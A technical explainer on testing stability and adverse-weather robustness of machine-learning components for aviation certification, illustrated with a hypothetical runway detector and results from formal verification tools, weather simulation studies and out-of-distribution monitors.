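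Testing 100 random points in the region will typically find a largest change of about 0.37, because only the two corners give 0.4. With ε at 0.5, this underestimate does not change the verdict. If ε were 0.38, however, the model would be unstable, and 100 random points would miss this about seven times in ten. The 3/n rule would still hold, since 100 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 3% and the true rate is about 0.3%, so the tester's only mistake would be to treat a low failure rate as a guarantee of stability.

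### Formal verification

Formal methods, the subject of one part of the international standard series ISO/IEC 24029, give a limit that holds for every point in the region. The method that requires the least computation is interval bounds, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for the result of each operation in the network in turn. In the example, 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The output therefore lies between 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

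The limit of 0.6 is valid but too high, and it can't prove that the model is stable when ε is 0.5. To reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.7 in the first term and 0.5 in the second. Interval bounds don't account for both terms containing the same x₁. In a network with many layers, the resulting overestimates build up, and the limit can become useless.

One remedy is to cut the region into pieces and bound each separately. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the limit to 0.5, which still isn't enough because the change must be strictly below ε. Cutting that range into quarters lowers the limit to 0.45 and completes the proof. Halving the range of x₂ instead of x₁ leaves the limit at 0.6. Another remedy is to carry linear expressions in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of plain numbers. Here that gives x₁ − 3x₂, which yields the exact answer of 0.4 in a single pass.

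Mixed-integer programming turns the search for the largest change into an optimisation problem. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le z - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

The variable a is a switch that forces y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. In the example, both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the solver needs no switches and finds 0.4 at once. Verification around the point (0.4, 0.4) would be harder, because x₁ − x₂ would range from −0.2 to 0.2 and the solver would have to check both settings. A network with 30 undecided switches has up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. This growth in combinations is the main reason verification tools run out of time.

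A constraint solver works on the same combinations but tries to derive a contradiction from the assumption that some point in the region changes the output by 0.5 or more. For an increase, x₁ − 3x₂ would have to be at least 0.5, but x₁ is at most 0.7 and x₂ is at least 0.1, so the expression can't exceed 0.4. The solver rules out a decrease in the same way, which proves stability. With ε at 0.38, it would instead return a counterexample such as (0.7, 0.1). The tool NeuralSAT also records why each combination failed, so it can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

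| Method, at (0.6, 0.2) | Largest change reported | Conclusion for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random points | about 0.37 | no failure found, no proof |
| Interval bounds | 0.6 | undecided |
| Interval bounds, x₁ in four pieces | 0.45 | proved stable |
| Linear expressions | 0.4 | proved stable |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.4 | proved stable |

The strongest current tools combine these ideas. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. On smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming.

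A flight computer rounds numbers, but Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic. They also note that a counterexample very close to a limit can appear or vanish depending on how the computer runs the network. An applicant who wants to use a proof for the inference model under IMP-09 therefore needs a tool that accounts for rounding, or a comfortable gap between the proven change and ε. The proof covers only the size of the change, so a stable model can still give wrong outputs.

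### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. It replaces the model with a new one that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy and takes a vote. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the most frequent label wins a share of at least p_A of the votes, and no other label wins more than p_B. The vote then can't change for any input within a radius

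$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Among all models that give "runway" a share p_A at x, the most fragile labels everything on one side of a flat boundary "runway" and everything on the other side "no runway". Moving the input a distance r straight towards that boundary lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other model with the same share at x, the vote remains "runway" for at least that distance.

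Sampling is still necessary, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. If 3,000 noisy copies all receive the label "runway", the 3/n rule gives a p_A of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels gives a radius of about 31.

A radius of 31 is small when the change is spread over a large image. Changing each of a million pixels by one level gives a change of length 1,000, so this radius allows only about 0.03 levels per pixel if all pixels change equally. Covering a change of 3 levels on every pixel would require a σ of about 970, nearly four times the full range from black to white, which would obliterate the image. The method is much better suited to small images or disturbances confined to a few pixels.

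For a numerical output such as the offset, developers can average the noisy outputs instead of counting votes. If the outputs lie within a range of width W, the average changes by at most W/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance between inputs. With offsets between −50 m and 50 m and a σ of 10, this bound is 4 m per grey level, which is far too loose for an ε of 0.10 m.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so an applicant who wants credit for it has to install that version and show that it is still accurate on noisy images. Using it might mean running the network thousands of times per frame. But unlike formal tools, the formula works for any network, however large or complicated.

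### The ForMuLA study

In April 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint study, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). According to EASA, the study addressed the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the study's model as a deep-learning system that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Its estimates are used for maintenance on the ground.

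*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that Collins and EASA checked stability, robustness and monotonicity, and tested how well the tools scale. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the expected direction when the readings change. Collins entered the same use case in the verification competition as three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The stability problems disturb 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity problems shift readings by 5% to 20%. Other problems require the estimate to stay within a given range as long as the inputs stay within theirs.

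Kirov, Rollini and colleagues at Collins (2023) published a closely related method in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They combine abstract interpretation, the family of bounding methods that includes interval bounds, with simulation, which tries to find an actual violation. The combination makes sense because when the bounds are too loose to prove stability, a tester cannot tell from them whether the model is stable.

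EASA reports that ForMuLA gave concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify stability and robustness, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. EASA's summary does not give the number of proofs and timeouts, but the competition's results do for the same use case. In 2026, seven tools each settled all 62 problems without timing out, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. An eighth tool, CORA, proved the same 45 but found none of the counterexamples, which the simulation step should find.

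Whether the 17 counterexamples count against the estimator depends on the δ that the applicant can justify, because a disturbance of 40% may be far larger than any the sensors would produce.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on rented cloud computers, with a time limit for each problem. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or by producing a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. Its results vary a good deal across a selection of problem sets, including one from the competition's second track.

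| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
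| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but its verification problems start with changes to a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved, even though each pixel value could change by only one grey level. Contributors had removed the easy cases from the transformer and photograph sets in advance, so these failure rates are higher than an applicant would see on ordinary images.

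A better indication comes from six image classifiers whose developers trained them to be provable. α,β-CROWN left about 5% of the 60,000 stability problems from their test images unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. On small photographs with disturbances of two grey levels, one of these networks labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and the tool could prove the correct label stable for 66.0%. With disturbances of eight levels, the figures for a network of the same type fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get a network that is easier to verify, and it is not clear that this is worthwhile for a landing aid.

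In 2023, Cofer thought that only networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, "not images", could meet the full set of assurance objectives. The competition results partly weaken that judgement, since tools can now prove stability for image networks with millions of parameters. But on the last problem set in the table, which is the closest in size to the runway detector's million pixels, the tools found six counterexamples and did not prove stability in any case.

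A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This might be a real advance, but a faulty tool could get the same score because the set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ACT ten times on other sets for wrong results or missing counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and declares a property proved if the estimate stays within the limits. Its developer concedes that such results are not sound. A tester who finds a change of 0.37 in the small network and concludes that it can't reach 0.38 makes the same mistake.

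The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, received no penalties in the main track, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Still, competition results are weak grounds for trusting a tool with aircraft. The organisers want to require tools in future to output proofs that a separate program can check. Applicants could then rely on a small checker instead of a large and constantly changing verifier.

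### From single points to the whole domain

Most of these proofs apply only near one chosen input. For the runway detector, a proof at one image covers only images that differ from it by less than 3 levels at every pixel. Two frames taken a second apart on the same approach differ by far more along the edges of the runway. Even ten thousand proofs would hardly ever cover a frame from a new flight, yet EASA asks for stability over the whole domain.

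Kirov and colleagues replace the property for the whole domain with a representative set of local properties at the points in the test data set. They leave deriving a limit on the resulting error to future work.

The 3/n rule can give a statistical limit on instability. Testers draw 3,000 images independently from the domain and try to prove that the model is stable around each one. If every proof succeeds, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of images from the same distribution have an unstable neighbourhood. This is a much stronger result than passing 3,000 trials with random noise, because each proof covers every disturbance below δ rather than a single random one. Rare conditions still need their own samples. If poor visibility makes up 1% of the distribution, the 3,000 images include only about 30 such cases, which alone support a limit of roughly 10%.

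*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses the word "global" for a result that covers 100 consecutive time steps of sensor data and is reported as a percentage. The result is useful for judging a period of operation, but those time steps cover far less than the whole domain.

When a model has only a few inputs, tools can check the entire input space by dividing it into pieces, but this is infeasible for an image with a million pixels. The cersyve problem set in the 2026 competition requires tools to check safety conditions for control systems with two to six inputs over the whole permitted range. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

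Another approach is to bound the slope of the function everywhere, and Cofer lists slope analysis as a promising technique. The small network from the worked example has three nonzero slopes, depending on which ReLU terms are active: (1, −3), (2, −2) and (−1, −1). The absolute values of the two numbers in each slope add up to at most 4. Moving each input by up to 0.1 therefore changes the output by at most 0.4, so the network is stable for ε = 0.5 at every point of the plane.

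Large networks have far too many combinations for this. A substitute that needs little computation multiplies together one worst-case factor per layer. In the example, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 and a limit of 0.6 everywhere. The limit is valid but, like the interval bounds, fails to prove stability.

Developers can also shrink the input space. The competition's LinearizeNN problems concern a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its developers joined it to an image generator, so the combined network has four inputs: the sideways position, the heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems. The runway detector's developers could try something similar, but the result would cover only images from the generator, and they would need separate evidence that it holds for real camera images.

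### Retraining with changed data and random seeds

When testers retrain the detector to check the stability of the learning algorithm under LM-11, they can use two groups of detectors to separate the effect of changed data from that of random seeds. The seeds set the initial parameters and the order of the training images. In the first group, the detectors learn from the same data but have different seeds. In the second group, the seeds also differ, and the developers replace some of the training images. Testers then measure how widely the reported offsets spread within each group.

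Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 m in the group where only the seeds differ and 0.05 m in the group where the data changes too. If the two influences are independent, their variances add, so the data change accounts for a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04 m. Without the seeds-only group, the testers would have attributed all 0.05 m to the data change. They can repeat the comparison for the other disturbances EASA names, such as labelling errors, and raise the share of wrong labels step by step to see whether the spread grows gradually or jumps.

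The average spread can hide disagreement in the cases that matter most. Retrained detectors are likely to agree on clear daylight approaches, which have thousands of examples in the training data, and to disagree in conditions with few examples. It therefore makes sense to report the spread separately for each band of visibility, distance and sun height.

Cost is the main obstacle, because each trial is a complete training run. If ten retrainings all produce acceptable detectors, the upper limit on the share of unacceptable ones is still 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to below 5% takes 59 acceptable results in a row. Developers of a large model may not be able to afford this, and might have to study a smaller version and argue that the results carry over.

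Learning theory has a stricter notion, uniform stability. A training procedure has it with constant β if replacing any one training example changes the model's loss, its penalty for error, by at most β on every possible input. When β is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, it implies a generalisation bound, which would connect LM-11 to the bounds under LM-04. Retraining can only give a lower bound on β, the largest change in loss that testers have found by replacing a single example.

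## How is robustness in adverse conditions tested?

Testing the runway detector in fog requires knowing the aircraft's true position, which a stability test does not. The true position is needed because the reported offset is allowed to change, as long as it stays close enough to the truth or comes with a warning. Testers also need fog, which they can't produce on demand for a test flight.

### What counts as a pass?

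Let y be the true offset and e the largest error the landing function can tolerate, and let m(x) be 1 when the component warns that its output for image x is unreliable. The component passes at x if

$$|f(x) - y| \le e \quad \text{or} \quad m(x) = 1.$$

The δ–ε condition for stability contains neither y nor m, so a detector can meet either criterion and fail the other. Suppose the tolerance e is 0.50 m, the stability limit ε is 0.10 m, and an aircraft is 2.00 m left of the centreline (all numbers for the detector are again invented). One detector reports 2.00 m in clear air and 2.35 m in haze. The 0.35 m change would break the stability limit if camera noise had caused it, but the detector passes in haze because its error is within the tolerance. Another detector reports 2.45 m in clear air and 2.54 m in haze. A change of 0.09 m would be within the stability limit, but this detector fails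 in haze because its error of 0.54 m exceeds the tolerance.

In light haze, the component should still give the correct offset. As fog thickens and obscures more of the image, it can give a less precise answer, such as "2 m left, give or take 1 m", which may be good enough far from the runway but not just above it. Once the runway is no longer visible in the image, the component should withhold the offset. Navigation engineers call the underlying property integrity. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator for runway approaches, defines it as trustworthy outputs combined with timely warnings when outputs should not be used.

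The formula has an obvious loophole, because a component that always warns would pass everywhere. An applicant therefore also has to limit how often the component warns when its output is right. Suppose the detector misses 20% of runways in heavy fog, and a monitor flags 90% of the misses and 5% of the correct detections. In 1,000 foggy approaches, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
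|---|---|---|---|
| Runway missed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Runway found | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The monitor cuts the rate of unflagged misses from 20% to 2%, but the crew loses 40 correct detections, a 4% loss of availability. The same monitor would be a nuisance in clear air. If the detector misses only 1 runway in 1,000 in those conditions, the monitor still flags about 50 correct detections, or about 55 false alarms for every true one. Pilots might learn to ignore it before they fly in fog.

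Testing whether the monitor catches the detector's misses takes many images, because only images in which the detector misses a runway can be used. In 100 foggy images, the detector misses about 20 runways. If the monitor flags 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of misses it flags is about 68% to 99%. If it flags 180 of 200 misses, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. Improving the detector makes the monitor harder to test, because finding each miss then takes more images.

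### Recording, simulating and painting in the weather

Real recordings are the most convincing test material but the hardest to get. Zhu and colleagues point out that flight testers cannot freely introduce adverse visual conditions or rare failures, or reproduce them systematically. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a collection of drone images of cities, adds weather to clear images because flying in heavy rain or dense fog was impractical. Airliners that already land in fog on radio guidance could carry a recording camera, but testers could not choose the density of the fog or repeat the same approach without fog.

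A simulator solves both problems and also supplies the exact position of the aircraft. *SimD3* (2026), a set of synthetic drone images, increased fog and snow by changing a single number in a game engine and kept the scene otherwise identical, so any change in a detector's score came from the weather. Simulation also suits corner cases because a game engine can calculate how a low sun, haze and a wet runway together affect the image, whereas fog painted over a photograph of a low sun leaves the glare and shadows as they were in clear air.

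Painting fog over a photograph is nevertheless the cheapest method, and the physics is simple. Light from an object fades with distance, and light scattered by the fog takes its place:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}).$$

J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, d is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the fog and β is the density of the fog. Suppose that in clear air runway paint measures 200 grey levels and asphalt 80, a contrast of 120 levels. If β is 0.003 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly 1,000 m, the contrast falls to 27 levels at 500 m and 6 levels at 1,000 m. At 2,000 m it is 0.3 levels, so rounding to whole grey levels removes most of it.

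The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which a photograph does not contain. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) estimates the distances from the image itself. Rain and night are harder to simulate. *FlyAwareV2* concludes that no such formula could produce them, because their appearance depends on reflections, materials and light sources, such as street lamps that are off in the original daytime image.

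The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 as a deliberately corrupted version of a large photograph collection. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities, so each photograph appears in 75 versions (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*). The corruptions include snow, frost, fog, motion blur, JPEG compression and several kinds of noise. In EASA's scheme, the noise would fall under stability and the weather under adverse conditions, but the benchmark averages them into a single score.

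Averaging this way is risky for safety. A model that is right 90% of the time under each of 14 other corruptions and 20% of the time in fog still averages 85%. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore also report each model's score under its worst corruption.

### Rare combinations and how much they count

A set of test images drawn in proportion to real traffic contains almost no corner cases. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) recommends adding corner cases to the test set and weighting them by how likely they are in operation. If heavy fog occurs on 1% of approaches but makes up half the test images, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so that the weighted miss rate reflects real traffic.

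The weighted rate is the right number for estimating overall risk, but a poor pass mark for fog. In the example, fog occurs on 1% of approaches, so a detector that misses 20% of runways in fog adds only 0.2 percentage points to the weighted rate. But even a small weighted rate can be too high. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues allow a runway detector to miss the runway on 1 approach in 10,000. With the monitor in the fog example, unflagged misses still occur on 2% of fog approaches. That is 2 in every 10,000 approaches overall, without counting misses in other conditions. It makes sense to set a limit for each condition and another for the weighted total.

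Testers can also let an algorithm choose the conditions. Durand and colleagues build on a statistical verifier by Moss and colleagues that treats the operational domain as a space of parameters, such as distance and approach angle. The verifier picks a small number of informative conditions, runs the model on them, fits a fast-to-compute approximation of where the model fails, and uses that to estimate the overall probability of failure. Its developers demonstrated it on a simulated landing system. It needs far fewer runs than random sampling, but it can find only failures that depend on parameters someone has listed, so it won't test the effect of runway wetness unless that is one of them.

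### What bad weather does to current detectors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured how a detector's performance falls as fog thickens. The task is to find drones in video taken from the ground, where the target is often distant and small, as in runway detection. They trained a standard detector, YOLOv5m, on clear images, then tested it on 91 separate videos in clear air and at ten levels of synthetic fog. The drones' positions and the backgrounds stayed the same at every level, so the original labels remained valid.

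The main measure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection counts as right if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. The mAP fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, mostly because the detector missed drones or gave them lower confidence scores. Most of the drop came in light to moderate fog. In one sample frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest fog levels but missed it at the third.

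The fog formula helps to explain the early drop. In the runway example at 500 m, raising β from 0 to 0.003 removes 93 of the 120 levels of contrast, and doubling it to 0.006 removes only another 21. A single "foggy" test setting can therefore be on either side of a steep drop, and testing only there doesn't locate the drop. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that tests with only a clear and an adverse setting underestimate the risk. For an operational design domain, the useful result is the visibility at which performance falls below the required level.

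They then trained a second detector on clear and foggy images together. It scored better at every fog level, by up to 0.320 mAP, but lost 9.1% of its accuracy in clear air, and its performance still collapsed in the thickest fog. This trade-off is good for a system that often meets moderate fog, but doubtful for one that rarely does, unless the system can switch between the two detectors.

But these gains may not carry over to real fog. The researchers made the fog thickest in the middle of each image, where most of the drones appear because an operator kept the camera pointed at them. They did not estimate distances, and they call their method a heuristic, not a physical depth map. The fog levels therefore don't translate into visibility in metres, and the second detector may partly have learned to detect drones in this particular fog pattern.

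Training a detector on bad-weather images generally seems to work better than cleaning up the images before detection. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison by Sakaridis and colleagues that found this for self-driving cars. The gain varies with the detector, however. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), researchers used a generative image editor to produce 4,270 fog, 4,484 rain and 4,780 night images. Training with such images raised the score in simulated rain from 0.380 to 0.435 for a YOLO model, but only from 0.680 to 0.688 for Faster R-CNN, which is within the spread between runs. Varying the fog density in the training data also helps. Mohamed and Huang found that training on 75% of the data with mixed densities gave results statistically indistinguishable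 from training on all of it with a single density.

There is less evidence on runways. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) provides about 110,000 synthetic images of approaches to major airports, all in good weather because some of its image sources cannot simulate other weather. Other runway datasets include different weather conditions, but Zhu and colleagues note that they consist mainly of single images and lack the continuous record of the aircraft's position needed to test a whole approach.

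A runway detector's score depends heavily on the measure used. In Bougacha and colleagues' tests, one detector scored 0.967 when a box only had to overlap the true one by half, and 0.697 when they averaged over stricter requirements. Even the stricter measure may not be demanding enough for landing. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) state in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that errors of more than two pixels in the position of a runway corner can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the direction of flight. A detector could therefore find every runway in haze but locate the corners too inaccurately to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway.

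The landing success rate is a measure closer to what the crew cares about. *Bayesian Data Augmentation and Training for Perception DNN in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2024) reports a success rate of 70% in clear conditions, by day and by night, and 50% at night with rain. Both rates are far below anything an aviation regulator would accept, but a safety assessment can directly use the 20-percentage-point drop in rain.

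### Does simulated weather predict results in real weather?

Agnihotri and colleagues studied this question in models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They scored many models trained on clear images, first on the synthetic corruptions at the middle severity and then on real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

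| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for a safety case. A correlation of 0.349 means that scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog, and synthetic frost predicted real-fog scores better. Some of the overall agreement may also arise simply because good models tend to do well on everything. Above all, a correlation describes whether the models come out in the same order, so it could be perfect even if every model scored 30 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog.

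Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared detection scores in real and simulated bad weather. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a laser scanner and two radars, and labelled 10,117 real and simulated frames. For one test, they trained a camera-based car detector on clear recordings, then ran it on real bad weather and on versions simulated with three published methods (3D_Corruptions_AD, MultiCorrupt and RoboDepth). The scores below are average precision for cars, out of 100.

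| Condition | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 |

The detector's score in simulated light snow was close to its score in real light snow, but in fog even the closest simulation method gave nearly three times the real score. A developer who relied on that method would have badly overestimated how well the detector works in fog. With a fourth method, Robo3D, the detector scored exactly 38.8 in every weather condition. This suggests that Robo3D left the camera images unchanged, so its results don't show how simulated weather affects the detector.

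A simulator can also underestimate performance. A detector that uses the laser scanner scored 37.6 in real fog but only 24.4 in simulated fog. Testers therefore cannot assume that a simulator's error is always in the same direction and correct for it with a fixed margin.

Some of the gap may come from the recordings. The simulated weather was based on clear drives in other places with other traffic, so fog was not the only difference between the simulated and real data. The real fog recordings contain 1,604 frames, or about 24 sequences of 20 seconds at the average frame count, and only some were used for testing, so a few unusually difficult drives could have lowered the score on real fog. But Agnihotri and colleagues also found fog to be a weak point using different data and a different task, so the problem is probably real.

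A detector's performance can drop when the simulator changes, even in good weather. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors that differed only in which of five image sources they were trained on, and tested each on airports it had not seen. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while the detector trained on all five sources had the best average performance. Because the image source matters this much even in sunshine, it is unwise to test a detector in fog from only one simulator.

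Zhu and colleagues propose a score that developers could use to show that simulated approach images resemble real ones. It is based on the features that a general-purpose vision network extracts from both. They distinguish this resemblance from task-level predictivity, which requires running the same detector on real and simulated images. One network can extract similar features from two sets of foggy images while a second network detects the runway in only one set.

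It is practical to use simulation to cover a wide range of conditions and real recordings to calibrate it. Durand and colleagues want applicants to validate any simulator through flight tests. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset with three calibrated fog densities, says that users should check results from the dataset on real measurements before applying them to real fog. Simulated failures are worth investigating even without such checks, but a simulated pass in fog should carry little weight until someone has compared simulated and real scores for the same detector at similar visibility.

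### Out-of-distribution inputs

Testers cannot list every unfamiliar input, so they have to use known ones as substitutes. For example, they can leave certain airports, cameras or seasons out of the training data and use them for testing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish changes in appearance, such as different lighting or a different sensor, from changes in content, such as a new class of object. The correct response depends on the type of change. If a new camera makes runways look slightly greener, the detector should ideally still report the right offset. If a large painted cross shows that the runway is closed, the component should warn the crew, because even an accurate offset is no help.

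The right response is less clear near the edge of the domain. Bougacha and colleagues defined a band of aircraft positions just outside the permitted approach cone and compared a detector trained only on runways inside the domain with another trained on the band as well. The first found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the band, and the second found 7,808. However, the second scored lower on runways strictly inside the domain (0.627 against 0.697), partly because the scoring counts every runway it finds in the band as a false detection. Whether detecting runways in the band is a fault depends on whether the system is supposed to keep guiding an aircraft that has drifted slightly off the approach, which the applicant has to decide before the test.

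### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs

One common kind of monitor measures how far an image lies from the training images. A network turns each image into a list of features z, and the developers calculate the average μ of these lists over the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary and which ones vary together. In service, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance,

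$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)},$$

and raises a flag when D exceeds a threshold.

With two unrelated features, D depends only on how many standard deviations an image is from the average on each. Suppose the training images have an average contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20. A foggy image with a contrast of 20 and a brightness of 160 is 3 standard deviations from the average in contrast and 2 in brightness, so D is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of ordinary images have a D below 2.45. A monitor with that threshold would flag the foggy image, but it would also flag 5% of ordinary images by mistake.

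Some other monitors use a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary images, and flag any image it reconstructs poorly. Others flag outputs in which the model has little confidence. Dario and colleagues note that most published monitors were built for models that assign one label to an image, and that very few exist for the more complex task of detecting objects.

Testers usually run a monitor on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar images and report the AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a perfect AUROC can still miss many of the errors made by the detector it checks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector is wrong on 30 of them and on 45 of the 900 ordinary ones. A monitor that flags exactly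 the 100 unfamiliar images has an AUROC of 1, but it catches only 30 of the 75 errors and discards 70 correct outputs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this criticism and show in experiments that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They propose judging a monitor by the wrong outputs it discards, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, adopts the same standard. This standard is better for a safety case because it directly gives the rate of unflagged misses and the loss of availability. Testing for unfamiliarity is still useful, because nobody can measure errors on situations that have never occurred, and an unfamiliar image is at least a reason for caution.

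Valentin and colleagues have built a monitor of the kind that Guérin's group favours for runway images. Their network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers, which the researchers break down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. They class a pattern as content if it responds the same way to images from four different sources, as a pattern for a runway edge should, and as style otherwise. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor checks whether enough of the relevant ones are present. If too few are, the system can discard the prediction.

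It reached an AUROC of 0.96, but on an artificial test set derived from LARD 2.0, whose images show only good weather. If the scores of good and bad inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC and a 5% false-alarm rate catches only about 80% of the bad inputs. In the fog example, 4% of runways would then be missed without a flag, twice as many as before.

Another check tests whether the runway corners reported by a detector fit a rectangle of the runway's known size, seen from some possible camera position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a monitor that measures how badly they fit. The mismatch followed the expected statistical distribution on ordinary images, and it clearly separated them from cases in which the researchers had artificially moved the far end of the runway by 184 m.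 The check needs no examples of fog or other unfamiliar conditions, but it cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. For example, it would miss the error if the detector reported the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because all four would still fit.

### Why look for adversarial inputs when there is no attacker?

In ordinary avionics software, tracing code to requirements exposes functions that no requirement calls for. Vidot and colleagues warn that training can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent. An adversarial search is a partial substitute for this tracing, because it looks for ways to make the particular model fail rather than starting from a requirement.

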